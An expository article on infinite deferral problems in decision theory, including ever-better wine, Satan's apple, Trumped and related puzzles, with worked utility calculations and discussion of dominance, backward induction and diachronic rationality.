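# Infinite Decision Problems in Which Every Step Favours Deferral: Satan's Apple and Ever-Better Wine

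## Background: single choices, plans, and options without a best

A deferral problem is an endless series of choices in which each step seems to favour waiting or continuing, but doing so at every step ends badly. In the ever-better wine, a case the philosopher John Pollock described in 1983, a bottle of wine improves every year for ever. Its owner has a reason each year to wait one more year, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. In the other standard example, Satan's apple, Eve may eat as many pieces as she likes of an infinitely divided apple, but she loses her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many.

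These puzzles belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and what she wants. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) introduced Satan's apple in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, a draft of an article that *Mind* published the following year. They presented it with six other puzzles about infinity and noted that none of those six had a universally accepted solution. In much the same way, the people in all these puzzles judge each act in a collection to be worth doing, do them all, and are certain to lose.

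### Utility, expected utility and dominance

Decision theorists represent how much an agent values an outcome by a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes she prefers more. When she does not know which outcome an act will bring, she calculates the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The standard theory is that she should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

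The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she either gets wet, worth 0, or walks dry and free, worth 10. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order.

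Chance plays little part in the wine and apple problems. The agent knows what each outcome is worth and may be unsure only about what she will do later.

One option dominates another if it is better whatever else happens and whatever else anyone chooses. An agent who sees that an option dominates its rivals seems to need no probabilities to choose it. The idea also applies to the parts of a larger choice, as Arntzenius and colleagues show with a short proof. In their example, someone must choose a complete outfit, and her green trousers go better than any other pair with every combination of shoes, socks and the rest. If she has finitely many outfits, at least one has the highest utility. No outfit without the green trousers can be among the best, because swapping them in would improve it. So she should choose an outfit that includes them.

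The proof's opening step requires an outfit with the highest utility. If there are infinitely many outfits, there may be no such outfit, and then it does not follow that she must wear the green trousers, even though they are still the dominant choice of trousers.

### Plans

A plan specifies what the agent does at every step. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, formalises this as a "comprehensive strategy", a function that assigns to every decision problem one of its available acts. A decision problem here consists of the agent's degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy therefore covers situations that the agent will never meet if she follows it. For example, a plan to drink the wine in year three also specifies what she would do in year five if she still had the bottle.

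For most purposes, a plan for the wine is a choice of a year in which to drink it, or a choice never to drink it. Such problems belong to optimal stopping, the theory of when to take a given action. UCLA's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* assigns a reward to stopping at each stage (y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on) and another, y∞, to never stopping. The value of y∞ is chosen separately and need not be close to the rewards for stopping very late. For the wine, y∞ is the utility of an undrunk bottle, say 0.

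### Values that approach a bound without reaching it

Suppose that drinking the wine in year n has utility n/(n + 1), so the values run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. None of them reaches 1, since the value for year n is 1/(n + 1) below it. But the values eventually exceed any number below 1. Year 100 gives 100/101, which is more than 0.99, and year 1,000 gives more than 0.999. So 1 is the least upper bound of the values, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

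A maximum is a least upper bound that is itself one of the values. The Singapore Mathematical Society (2024) uses the series 1/2, 1, 2/3, 1, 3/4, 1 and so on, whose least upper bound is again 1. Because 1 also occurs in the series, it is the maximum, and an agent who chooses from that list has a best option. Without the 1s, she would have no best option, although the values would still come arbitrarily close to 1. A finite list of values always has a maximum, so the difficulty never arises in ordinary choices.

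Utilities may also have no upper bound. This does not require any consequence to have infinite value, since the standard theory assigns a real number to each one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. In an example of Meacham's, an agent will receive n dollars, where n is any natural number she names, and her utility rises in proportion to the money. Whatever number she names, the next one would have been better, so she cannot maximise expected utility. Meacham mentions two ways of amending the theory. It could let her settle for an option that is good enough, or it could rank the options as better and worse without identifying a right choice.

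Arntzenius and colleagues think it matters whether the options' utilities have an upper bound. Suppose God offers someone any finite lifespan she likes. If the utility of a longer life keeps rising towards a least upper bound, they see room for a vague guideline that she should pick a very large number, which will bring her very close to the bound. If utility grows in proportion to length, there is no bound to approach, and they would say only that asking for two years is better than asking for one, three is better than two, and so on.

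Lacking a best option is awkward but need not be ruinous. If an agent will receive whatever sum she names, and she names a million dollars, she gets a million dollars, even though she could have named more. In a deferral problem, the agent also makes her choice in steps and can go on for ever without settling.

Each step may offer only two options, such as drinking and waiting, even when there are infinitely many plans. Mathematicians are still studying whether problems with endlessly many steps have a best plan. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) consider Markov decision processes, models in which an agent acts at each stage, collects a reward and moves to a new state that depends on her action. They suppose that she judges a strategy by a kind of average over all the stages that gives no weight to any single stage. Earlier results by Neyman imply that, with finitely many states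 and actions, she has a best strategy if the average meets a condition called the time value of money principle. Flesch and colleagues dropped that condition and constructed a counterexample in which no strategy is best.

### Reasoning backwards from the last year

Backward induction solves a series of choices by starting with the last one and working back to the first. Suppose the same wine, worth n/(n + 1) in year n, turns to vinegar after year ten, so the owner gets 0 unless she drinks it by then. In year ten, drinking gives her 10/11, about 0.909, and waiting gives her nothing, so she drinks. Knowing this, in year nine she can value waiting at 0.909, which is more than the 0.900 she would get by drinking, so she waits. In year eight, drinking would give her 0.889, so she waits again. The same reasoning applies in every earlier year, back to year one, when drinking would give 0.5. She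 therefore plans to wait until year ten and then drink.

Let yₙ be the value of drinking in year n and Vₙ the best she can get if the bottle is still full when year n begins. Then V₁₀ = y₁₀, and for every earlier year Vₙ is the larger of yₙ and Vₙ₊₁. The first equation gives V₁₀, and the second then gives V₉, V₈ and so on back to the first year.

A later deadline makes the calculation longer and the wine better. With a hundred years she gets 100/101, and with a thousand she gets 1,000/1,001. Without a deadline, there is no year in which she has to drink, so there is no final value like V₁₀ to work back from. The second equation still links each year to the next, but it no longer determines the values. It holds if she assumes that Vₙ is 1 in every year, since 1 is larger than any yₙ, but it also holds if she assumes that Vₙ is 5 in every year, although no plan could give her 5. On either assumption,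 waiting looks better than drinking in every year, but if she always waits, she gets 0.

Looking only one step ahead can also fail when there is no last stage. This method compares stopping now with going on for exactly one more stage and then stopping. A theorem in UCLA's *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that the method is optimal if there is a last stage and if the comparison, once it favours stopping, would favour it at every later stage too. The ten-year bottle meets both conditions, so the method gives its owner the right answer. The same chapter then considers two problems with no last stage, in which one more step always looks worthwhile. There the method is "the worst of all stopping rules", because the agent continues for ever and receives nothing.

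### Causal and evidential decision theory

An agent without a last step to reason from may still have beliefs about what she will do later, and decision theorists disagree about how those beliefs should bear on her choice now. Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theorists also count what the act is evidence for, including things the agent cannot affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take an open box containing $1,000 as well. If the predictor foresees either choice with probability 0.9, evidential theorists value taking only the closed box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Causal theorists reply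 that taking both dominates, because the money is already in the closed box or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

In a deferral problem, the agent's later choices can take the place of the prediction. If Eve refuses a piece of apple now, she has some evidence that she will refuse others, since she will be weighing the same considerations. This is true even if her refusal has no effect on her later choices. Evidential decision theorists count this evidence in favour of refusing, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not.

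### How deferral differs from procrastination

Endless deferral differs from ordinary procrastination, which involves either a shift in preferences or a weak will. To see how preferences can shift, suppose a student divides any future effort by one plus the number of days until she has to make it. Writing an essay will take 6 units of effort on Monday or 9 on Tuesday. A week before that Monday, the two efforts weigh 6/8 = 0.75 and 9/9 = 1, so she plans to write it on Monday. On Monday they weigh 6 and 9/2 = 4.5, so she prefers to wait, although she has learned nothing new. Her preference would not have reversed if she had discounted exponentially, reducing the weight of effort by the same fraction for each day of delay.

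Huang and Zhou (2018), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, analyse stopping problems with this kind of non-exponential discounting and infinitely many stages. They look for an equilibrium, which is roughly a stopping policy that the agent would not want to abandon at any later date, given that she will follow it afterwards. They prove that when impatience declines with delay, such policies exist and one of them does better than all the others at all times.

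The owner of the ever-better wine has no such conflict with her later self. In both year one and year fifty, she prefers a later glass to an earlier one and any glass to none. She need not be weak-willed either. Each time she waits, she does what she judges to be better at that point, so reminding her of what she really wants would not change her choice.

Arntzenius and colleagues contrast Satan's apple with the story of Ulysses, who had reason to tie his own hands before he reached the Sirens because he expected their song to distort his values. Philosophers had long understood that kind of case. Arntzenius and colleagues present Satan's apple as a new kind, in which someone who is perfectly rational throughout and whose values never change can still need the power to commit themselves.

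Philosophers still disagree about whether such a person is perfectly rational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, find "no obvious defect of rationality" in the preferences of agents who face these problems. They also show that the same agents are open to a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave her worse off. Philosophers usually take this as a sign of circular preferences, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but the wine owner's preferences are not circular.

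## Ever-better wine and other problems of when to stop

John Pollock posed the puzzle of the ever-better wine in "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", in the journal *Noûs*. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, he contrasted the bottle with an ordinary fine wine, which improves for a while and then goes bad, and asked, "When should we drink it?" No year maximises expected utility (the "expectation value" of the title). Pollock later allowed for a similar difficulty in real life. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003), he built a theory of planning for agents whose plans might improve without limit.

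To remove the ordinary reasons for drinking sooner, suppose that the owner will live for ever and that the bottle can never be lost or damaged. She will drink all the wine on one occasion. She cares only about how good it is when she drinks it, so delay alone does not make it worth less to her.

### Bounded and unbounded wine

From here on, drinking the wine in year n is worth 1 − 1/n, and never drinking it is worth 0. These are the values from the background section shifted one year later, so the wine is worth 0 in year one and 1/2 in year two. Their least upper bound is still 1. In a second version of the puzzle, drinking in year n is worth n, so the values have no upper bound.

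| Year of drinking | Bounded wine | Gain from one more year | Unbounded wine | Gain from one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.0091 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.000099 | 100 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Delaying the bounded wine from year n to year n + 1 gains the owner (1 − 1/(n + 1)) − (1 − 1/n) = 1/(n(n + 1)). The gain shrinks quickly but is never zero. An owner who drinks in year 100 therefore gives up less than 0.01, however long she might otherwise have waited. Most people would think she had done well enough.

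The owner of the unbounded wine cannot console herself this way. If she drinks in year 100, she gets 100, when she could have had a million by waiting until year one million. Whatever year she picks, some later year would have been a thousand times better. But she too gets nothing if she never drinks.

### No year is best

One of the two difficulties with the wine is that no year is the best one to drink it. This difficulty does not depend on making choices one after another, because it also arises when God lets someone name any finite lifespan, which is a single choice.

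The wine problem becomes a choice of this kind if a merchant keeps the bottle and serves it in whatever year the owner writes on a form, which she fills in once and cannot change. She still has no best year to write, but if she writes "100", she will drink a wine worth 0.99, and she gets nothing only if she writes "1" or "never".

Arntzenius and colleagues also ask what would cause someone choosing a lifespan to name one number rather than another, if there is always a better one. They do not find this puzzle about motivation especially troubling, and compare it with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. The ass has no reason to prefer either bale, but nobody thinks it must therefore starve. It will go to one of them, and a person who must name a lifespan will likewise name one.

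The comparison with Buridan's ass is useful, but the ass is in a better position. Neither of its bales is better than the other, so once it starts eating it has nothing to regret. Someone who asks for a million years can see at once that she could have had two million, which would have been better. The same problem arises with any larger number she switches to, so she can avoid endless revision only by stopping at a number she knows she could improve on.

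### Comparing only this year with next year

The second difficulty does depend on choosing in steps. Suppose the owner keeps the bottle at home and decides each year by comparing drinking now with drinking next year. In year ten she compares 9/10 with 10/11 and waits. In year eleven she compares 10/11 with 11/12 and waits again. Since the later figure is always higher, she never drinks.

The arithmetic in each of these comparisons is correct, and a plan to drink in year eleven really is better than a plan to drink in year ten. The mistake is to treat waiting in year ten as equivalent to drinking in year eleven. Waiting only leaves her with a full bottle and another decision. If she will make that decision by the same method, she will never drink the wine, and waiting is worth 0.

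This is easy to miss because each year of waiting looks like a gain. By year 100, the yearly gains add up to 0.99, which is what the wine would be worth if she drank it then. Over infinitely many years, they add up to 1. But these gains are improvements in the wine, and she benefits from them only if she drinks it.

In a problem of this kind, the second difficulty cannot arise unless the first does too. If some year were best, an owner who reached it would have no reason to wait for the next. With ever-better wine, looking further ahead would not help, because an owner who compared this year with the next ten would still find a better year among them and would still wait.

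The owner can settle the first difficulty by picking a year, but she will still have a reason to wait when that year arrives. Suppose she decides that 0.99 is good enough and that she will drink in year 100. In year 100, she can drink for 0.99 or wait a year for about 0.9901. The comparison that led her to wait in year ten still favours waiting. The merchant's form would have prevented her from acting on it, but at home she is free to wait, so she needs a reason to keep to her decision as well as a way of reaching one.

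Waiting is better than drinking now if she will drink in some later year, but worse if she never will. So the comparison, though it seems to favour waiting, does not show that waiting dominates drinking. Whether she should wait depends on whether she expects to drink the wine later.

Suppose that in year ten she thinks that if she waits, she will either drink in year eleven or never drink at all. Drinking now is worth 0.9. Waiting is worth 10/11 multiplied by the probability that she will drink in year eleven, so it is better only if that probability is above 0.99. In year n the probability must be above 1 − 1/n², which is 0.9999 in year 100. The confidence she needs in herself therefore grows each year, even though her lengthening record of waiting gives her less reason for it.

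With the unbounded wine, she can be less sure that she will drink it and still have reason to wait. The probability that she will drink it must be above n/(n + 1), but this threshold also rises towards certainty, from about 0.91 in year ten to 0.99 in year 100. If we again assume that an owner who waits will drink next year or not at all, then one who saw even a one in a thousand chance of never drinking if she waited another year would stop waiting by year 32 with the bounded wine and by year 999 with the unbounded wine.

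### A charitable trust that grows while it waits

Arntzenius and colleagues mention a realistic variant, with no immortal owner or magical wine, in a puzzle that Landesman published in 1995. Someone invests money in a charitable trust, and when she closes the trust, the income will go to an organisation that fights famine and poverty. She expects the money to grow somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. Each year, it seems that she could do more good by waiting another year.

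Suppose the fund grows by 5 per cent a year and the need by 3 per cent. The share of the need that the fund can meet then grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, doubling after 36 years and reaching nearly seven times its starting level after a century. Each year of waiting adds more than the one before, unlike in the unbounded wine, where each year adds the same amount. The donor's reason for waiting therefore grows stronger as time passes, even though the trust feeds nobody if she never closes it.

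The trust also differs from the wine in who loses by waiting. The wine owner gives up a glass now for a better one that she will drink herself later. Most of the people who go hungry while the trust grows are not the people it will eventually feed. A donor who counts everyone equally, whenever they live, may think that being able to help more people later is reason enough to wait. A donor who thinks that people starving now have a special claim on her would not accept the first step of the argument, because she does not see a year's delay as simply a gain.

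Realistic assumptions also weaken the puzzle, because a fund that always grows faster than the need will eventually be large enough to meet all of it. If the trust begins with a millionth of the money required to end famine and poverty, at these rates it will have enough after about 720 years. Waiting longer would bring no benefit, so the problem has a natural end, like an ordinary wine that peaks very late. It is endless only if a larger fund could always do more good. The donor may still be wrong to wait for centuries, but for other reasons, such as the risk that the trust will fail or the claims of people alive now.

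### The devil's offer: chance and a cost of waiting

Arntzenius and colleagues also name the "Devil's offer", a puzzle Gracely published in 1988, as a related problem. Unlike the wine problem, this kind of offer can involve both chance and a drawback to waiting. Suppose a woman in Hell may play a game once, on a day of her choice, for a place in Heaven. If she loses, she must stay in Hell. Her probability of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, and n/(n + 1) on day n. Each day she can improve her chances by waiting, but if she always waits, she never plays.

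If she puts a finite value on Heaven, the disutility of waiting solves her problem. Suppose winning is worth 1,000 more to her than losing, and each day of delay has a disutility of 1. Waiting from day n to day n + 1 raises her probability of winning by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). On day 30 this is 1/992, so waiting adds slightly more than 1 to the expected value of the game, and she should wait. On day 31 it is 1/1,056, so waiting adds slightly less than 1. Day 31 is therefore the best day to play. She can find it by comparing today with tomorrow, because the comparison favours playing on day 31 and every later day.

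A small charge would have the same effect on the bounded wine. If storing the bottle cost 0.001 a year, the owner would do best to drink it in year 32, when the next year's improvement would no longer cover the charge. The bounded puzzle therefore arises only if storage is free or the charge shrinks fast enough to stay below the yearly gains. The unbounded wine improves by 1 every year, so a fixed yearly charge of less than 1 would never give her a reason to stop.

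Heaven, however, is supposed to last for ever. If every day there counts equally, Heaven has infinite value, and even a tiny increase in the chance of getting there seems worth another day in Hell. The woman is then in the same position as the wine owner again, because she has a reason to wait every day but waiting for ever would be a disaster.

Expected utility does not quite support her reasoning. An infinite prize multiplied by a probability of either 1/2 or 0.999 is infinite, so playing on the first day is as good as playing on the thousandth. She needs a further principle to conclude that she should wait, such as the principle that a greater chance of the same infinite good is better than a smaller one. That principle is hard to deny, but it goes beyond the standard theory, which gives each outcome a finite utility. The problem arises in the two wine cases without this principle.

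### Trumped

Arntzenius and colleagues adapted "Trumped" from a puzzle that Arntzenius published with McCarthy in 1997. In it, waiting is itself unpleasant and chance plays no part. Donald Trump has arrived in Purgatory, where he will stay for ever unless he accepts a deal from God. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he may spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him another two days in Heaven if he first spends one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening, Trump always accepts, and he spends eternity in Hell.

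Suppose a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. If Donald accepts n deals and then refuses, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of 2n − n = n. Ten deals leave him 10 ahead and a hundred leave him 100 ahead, as in the unbounded wine case. If he accepts every deal, he spends every day in Hell and never reaches the days in Heaven he has earned.

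The worst outcome is therefore much worse than in the wine puzzle. An owner who never drinks is no worse off than if she had never had the bottle, but Donald would have been far better off refusing the first deal and staying in Purgatory. His suffering also comes first, so after a hundred deals he has suffered for a hundred days and enjoyed none of the two hundred days God owes him.

His suffering so far does not give him a reason to stop, because he can no longer avoid it. On the hundredth evening he can go to Heaven at once for 200 days, or spend one more day in Hell and then go to Heaven for 202 days, which is worth 201 after subtracting the extra day in Hell. If he compares only these two options, he will accept the extra day. He then makes the same mistake as the wine owner, because accepting tonight does not ensure that he will refuse tomorrow.

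Arntzenius and colleagues likewise argue that Donald goes wrong by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. A deal that would be good on its own may not be good when combined with others. If he will accept every later deal anyway, tonight's deal brings him no days in Heaven.

They also complain that the story, as they first tell it, does not contain enough information to settle which deals he should accept. It leaves out what happens if he refuses, whether God will come back with another offer after he has spent some time in Heaven or Purgatory, and whether he knows in advance what the offers will be. These gaps matter a good deal:

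- If a refusal ends the offers for good, Donald has a stopping problem. He can choose how many deals to accept before he refuses one, and there is no best number.
- If God returns whenever Donald's time in Heaven runs out, he can accept one deal, refuse the next, enjoy his two days and start again. He would then spend two days out of every three in Heaven for ever. He would accept infinitely many deals without coming to any harm, because he would stop to collect what he had earned.
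- If Donald has good reason each evening to think that this offer is the last, accepting it is sensible, and he ends badly because he is mistaken about the offers. After a thousand evenings, though, he would have little reason to think so.

So there is no single answer to what Donald should have done. Arntzenius and colleagues think that pointing out his neglect of later offers resolves the puzzle as they stated it, but they find this unsatisfying. They devised Satan's apple to show how an agent could take all her later choices into account and still find that each step favours going on.

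## Satan's apple: one more piece is always better

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take any pieces she likes and will eat whatever she takes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden for her greed. She cares most about staying in Eden and, after that, about eating as much of the apple as she can.

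Arntzenius and colleagues gave only this order of priorities, and Meacham later added numbers. In his version, Satan cuts the apple so that piece 1 is half of it, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth, and so on. For Eve, eating a piece is worth the fraction of the apple it makes up, and losing Eden is worth −10. Each piece is half of what remained before it, so the first n pieces are together worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

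| What Eve takes | Value of the apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piece 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten pieces | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Every piece except piece 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| Every piece | 1 | −10 | −9 |

If Eve takes finitely many pieces, her total is at least 0 and can come as close to 1 as she likes without reaching it. If she takes infinitely many, her total is above −10 and at most −9. Taking every piece gives her −9, which is the best she can do if she loses Eden but nine units worse than taking none.

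### Satan's argument

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, she will stay in Eden whether or not she takes this one, and taking it gains her 1/2. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden either way, and taking piece 1 still gains her 1/2. The same reasoning applies to piece 2, which gains her 1/4, and to every other piece. His argument is as follows:

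1. For each piece, taking it is better than refusing it, whatever Eve does with the other pieces.
2. If an option is better than its alternative whatever else she does, Eve must choose it to be rational.
3. So Eve must take every piece.

Donald went wrong in "Trumped" by ignoring the deals he would accept later. Eve avoids that mistake because Satan's comparison covers every combination of choices she might make about the other pieces.

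The comparison is also correct, because no single piece can turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If Eve instead lost Eden for taking more than a hundred pieces, and she was going to take exactly a hundred others, she would have an excellent reason to refuse one more. But since she loses Eden only if she takes infinitely many, the penalty doesn't affect the comparison for any piece. If Satan raised it from 10 to a million, taking piece 1 would still be better by exactly 1/2.

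### Choosing all the pieces at once

In the all-at-once version, Eve makes a single decision about which pieces to take. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that taking each piece dominates refusing it, but they deny that she must therefore take it. If a rational agent always had to choose dominant options, Eve would have to take every piece, which is absurd because she has plenty of better choices, such as taking nothing. So an agent with infinitely many options need not choose the dominant one in each part of her decision.

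The principle works in ordinary cases because, with finitely many options, there is always a best overall choice, as the proof about the green trousers in the background section shows. Giving it up here is therefore not just a response to an unwelcome result.

Part of that proof also applies to Eve. A best selection of pieces would have to include piece 1, because adding piece 1 would improve any selection without it. It would have to include piece 2 for the same reason, and so on through the whole apple. But the only selection that includes every piece is worth −9, which is not the best she can do. So there is no best selection, and Eve cannot be irrational for failing to choose one. If Satan had cut only ten pieces and set no penalty, the best selection would be all ten, and Eve would reach it by following his argument.

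Eve still has to choose, and she could improve any finite selection by adding a piece. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she might take some very large finite number of pieces. With Meacham's sizes, she needs only a modest number, since the first twenty pieces leave less than a millionth of the apple uneaten.

### Choosing one piece at a time

In the one-at-a-time version, Eve decides about each piece in turn, ever faster. Meacham has Satan offer the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece by the end of two minutes. If Eve could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, for example, she would in effect be back in the all-at-once version. We therefore assume that she cannot bind herself and can reconsider at every piece.

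The reply to Satan's argument in the all-at-once version does not help her now, because it relied on her having infinitely many options and no best one. Here she has only two options at a time, taking the piece or refusing it, and one of them may well be better.

Arntzenius and colleagues find a different gap in the argument. Satan compares taking piece 1 with refusing it while holding Eve's later choices fixed, but her choice about piece 1 might change them. Suppose she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. Then taking it leads to −9 and refusing it leads to 0, so she should refuse. Satan's argument therefore also needs the premise that Eve is certain her present choice will not influence her later ones.

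Even a weak influence could matter. Suppose taking a piece makes Eve more likely to take infinitely many, and ignore any effect on how much apple she eats later. Piece 1 is worth 0.5, so a rise of 5 percentage points would cancel the gain, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Piece 10 is worth about 0.001, so a rise of about 0.01 percentage points would be enough. If Eve suspects that each piece strengthens a habit of taking more, she has good reason to stop soon, unless the effect shrinks as fast as the pieces do.

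But refusing a piece will save Eve only if its effect on her later choices is extremely reliable, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. Suppose that if she refuses piece 1, she will have a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. Since there are infinitely many pieces, the probability that she would accept infinitely many of them is 1. She would have given up half the apple by refusing piece 1 and lost Eden anyway.

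### The no-influence case

In the no-influence case, Eve is certain at every step that her present choice has no effect on her later ones. Satan's missing premise is then true, and Arntzenius and colleagues accept his conclusion that Eve is rationally required to take every piece, even though she will lose Eden as a result.

Deciding in advance to take a million pieces and then stop would not help her. After the millionth piece, she will be free to abandon the plan, and taking another will have a higher expected utility than refusing it.

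Meacham reaches the same result with his numbers. He points out that evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory here if Eve thinks her choice about one piece is no evidence of her choices about the others. He finds the result troubling because Eve understands the rules and still makes choices that she knows will end in disaster.

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make their verdict easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors, each of whom decides about one piece. The advisors choose at the same time, in separate cubicles, and care only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 is certain that he cannot influence the others, and we can even suppose that they have already chosen. Whether Eve stays in Eden depends on whether finitely or infinitely many of the others take their pieces, so his choice cannot affect it. He can still get her a little more apple, so he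 should take piece 37, even though it is less than a hundred-billionth of the whole if the pieces have the sizes Meacham gives them.

Every other advisor is in the same position, so together they get Eve expelled from Eden, unless they treat their own refusals as evidence about what the others will do, as evidential decision theorists might.

Eve's advisors all want the same thing, so their problem is not a conflict of interest. When finitely many people share an aim and each has finitely many options, some combination of choices serves the aim best, and no one can improve on it by changing only their own choice. Eve's advisors have no best combination. Whenever their choices would keep her in Eden, infinitely many of them have refused their pieces, and any one of those advisors could make her better off by taking the piece instead.

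### Can one person be as blameless as the advisors?

No advisor could have helped Eve by choosing differently, so it is hard to see what any of them did wrong. But when Eve chooses for herself, she makes every decision with the same aim and can remember what she has already taken. If we blame her, it will probably be for the whole series of choices. No advisor is responsible for that series, because none of them decides how many pieces she takes altogether.

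Arntzenius and colleagues deny that a series of choices must meet any standard of rationality beyond those that apply to each choice. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a standard for the whole series could not motivate anyone to act. If each choice is perfectly rational, they see no further grounds in decision theory for criticising the person who makes them.

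Eve's situation lends some support to this. If a rule forbade her to take infinitely many pieces, she could still take piece 37, or any other single piece, without breaking it. The rule would therefore never give her a decisive reason to refuse the piece in front of her.

However, many ordinary aims work the same way. Someone who wants to learn the piano can skip today's practice without giving up her aim, and she can do the same tomorrow. But if she never practises, we may well think she has been irrational, even if we cannot name a day on which she had to practise. Chrisoula Andreou discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, Eve could be irrational over her whole minute of choosing, even if each choice was faultless. This criticism could not apply to an advisor, who makes only one choice.

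Philosophers disagree about whether any basic standards of rationality apply across time. Brian Hedden defends the view that every basic requirement concerns an agent at a single time, which Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls "Time-Slice Rationality". The view has some appeal, because what it makes sense for someone to do seems to depend on her present perspective, which may not include what she actually did last week. But suppose someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. He has the same banana and ten cents less. This seems irrational, although it is not obvious that he broke any requirement at either moment.

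Doody does not take sides, but he explains why some series of choices would seem irrational even if Hedden were right. He thinks people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves, and that a series of choices looks irrational when someone missed a chance to hide something unflattering. In one of his examples, a game-show contestant adds a $50 voucher to a beach holiday, then has a change of heart and takes a skiing holiday without the voucher. On Doody's account, she seems irrational because she could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday.

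Eve could likewise stop after any piece and say she had always meant to take exactly that many. Doody's account would therefore help explain why she seems more at fault than the advisors, without implying that she is.

A standard for whole series of choices could forbid any series that leaves Eve worse off than refusing every piece. She would break it by taking the whole apple, but not by taking a million pieces. The standard could not forbid every series that is worse than another available one, because that would rule out everything she could do, including stopping after a million pieces.

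Arntzenius and colleagues allow that a person can be at fault for failing to guide her own later choices. In a footnote, they describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". They think he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time, and doing so would have made him more likely to win. If he could not have formed that intention, they think he did nothing irrational. Fred's intention would be easier to keep than Eve's plan to stop at a million, because he never has a reason to abandon it, while Eve can always do better by taking the next piece.

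A real person can usually influence her later choices, at least through memory and resolve. Someone who objects that Eve could simply decide to stop may therefore be rejecting the assumption that she has no such influence, rather than the verdict that follows from it. If we grant the assumption, the advisors case gives good support to the claim that Eve should take each piece. But it does not show that she is beyond criticism for the series as a whole. That would also require accepting that only single choices can be irrational, which the advisors case cannot settle because each person in it makes only one choice.

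### How the apple differs from the wine

With the ever-better wine, the owner's present choice affects her later ones, because once she has drunk the wine she has nothing left to decide. Eve's choice need not affect her later ones, because Satan will offer her the next piece whether she takes this one or refuses it.

Unlike Eve's reason to take a piece in the no-influence case, the wine owner's reason to wait also depends on what she will do later. Another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss, "Rouble trouble", falls between the two. At 12:00 the Bank of Russia offers Donald ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he then has. It repeats the offer with ten new roubles at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before 1:00. Each time he accepts, he gains nine roubles overall. But if he accepts every offer, he burns rouble 1 at 12:00, rouble 2 at 12:30 and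 every other rouble at some time before 1:00, so he has none left by then.

The table shows how much an agent gains by going on at the tenth step, depending on what happens afterwards.

| Tenth step | Gain if the agent stops at the next step | Gain if the agent never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the bounded wine past year ten | 0.0091 | −0.9 |
| Accepting the tenth offer of roubles | 9 roubles | 0 |
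| Taking the tenth piece of apple | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

If the wine owner doubts that she will ever drink the wine, she has a reason to drink it now. But in the no-influence case, doubts about her later choices give Eve no reason to stop, because even if she is certain that she will take every later piece, refusing piece 1 would leave her with −9.5 instead of −9.

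## Why a series of better plans can lead to the worst one

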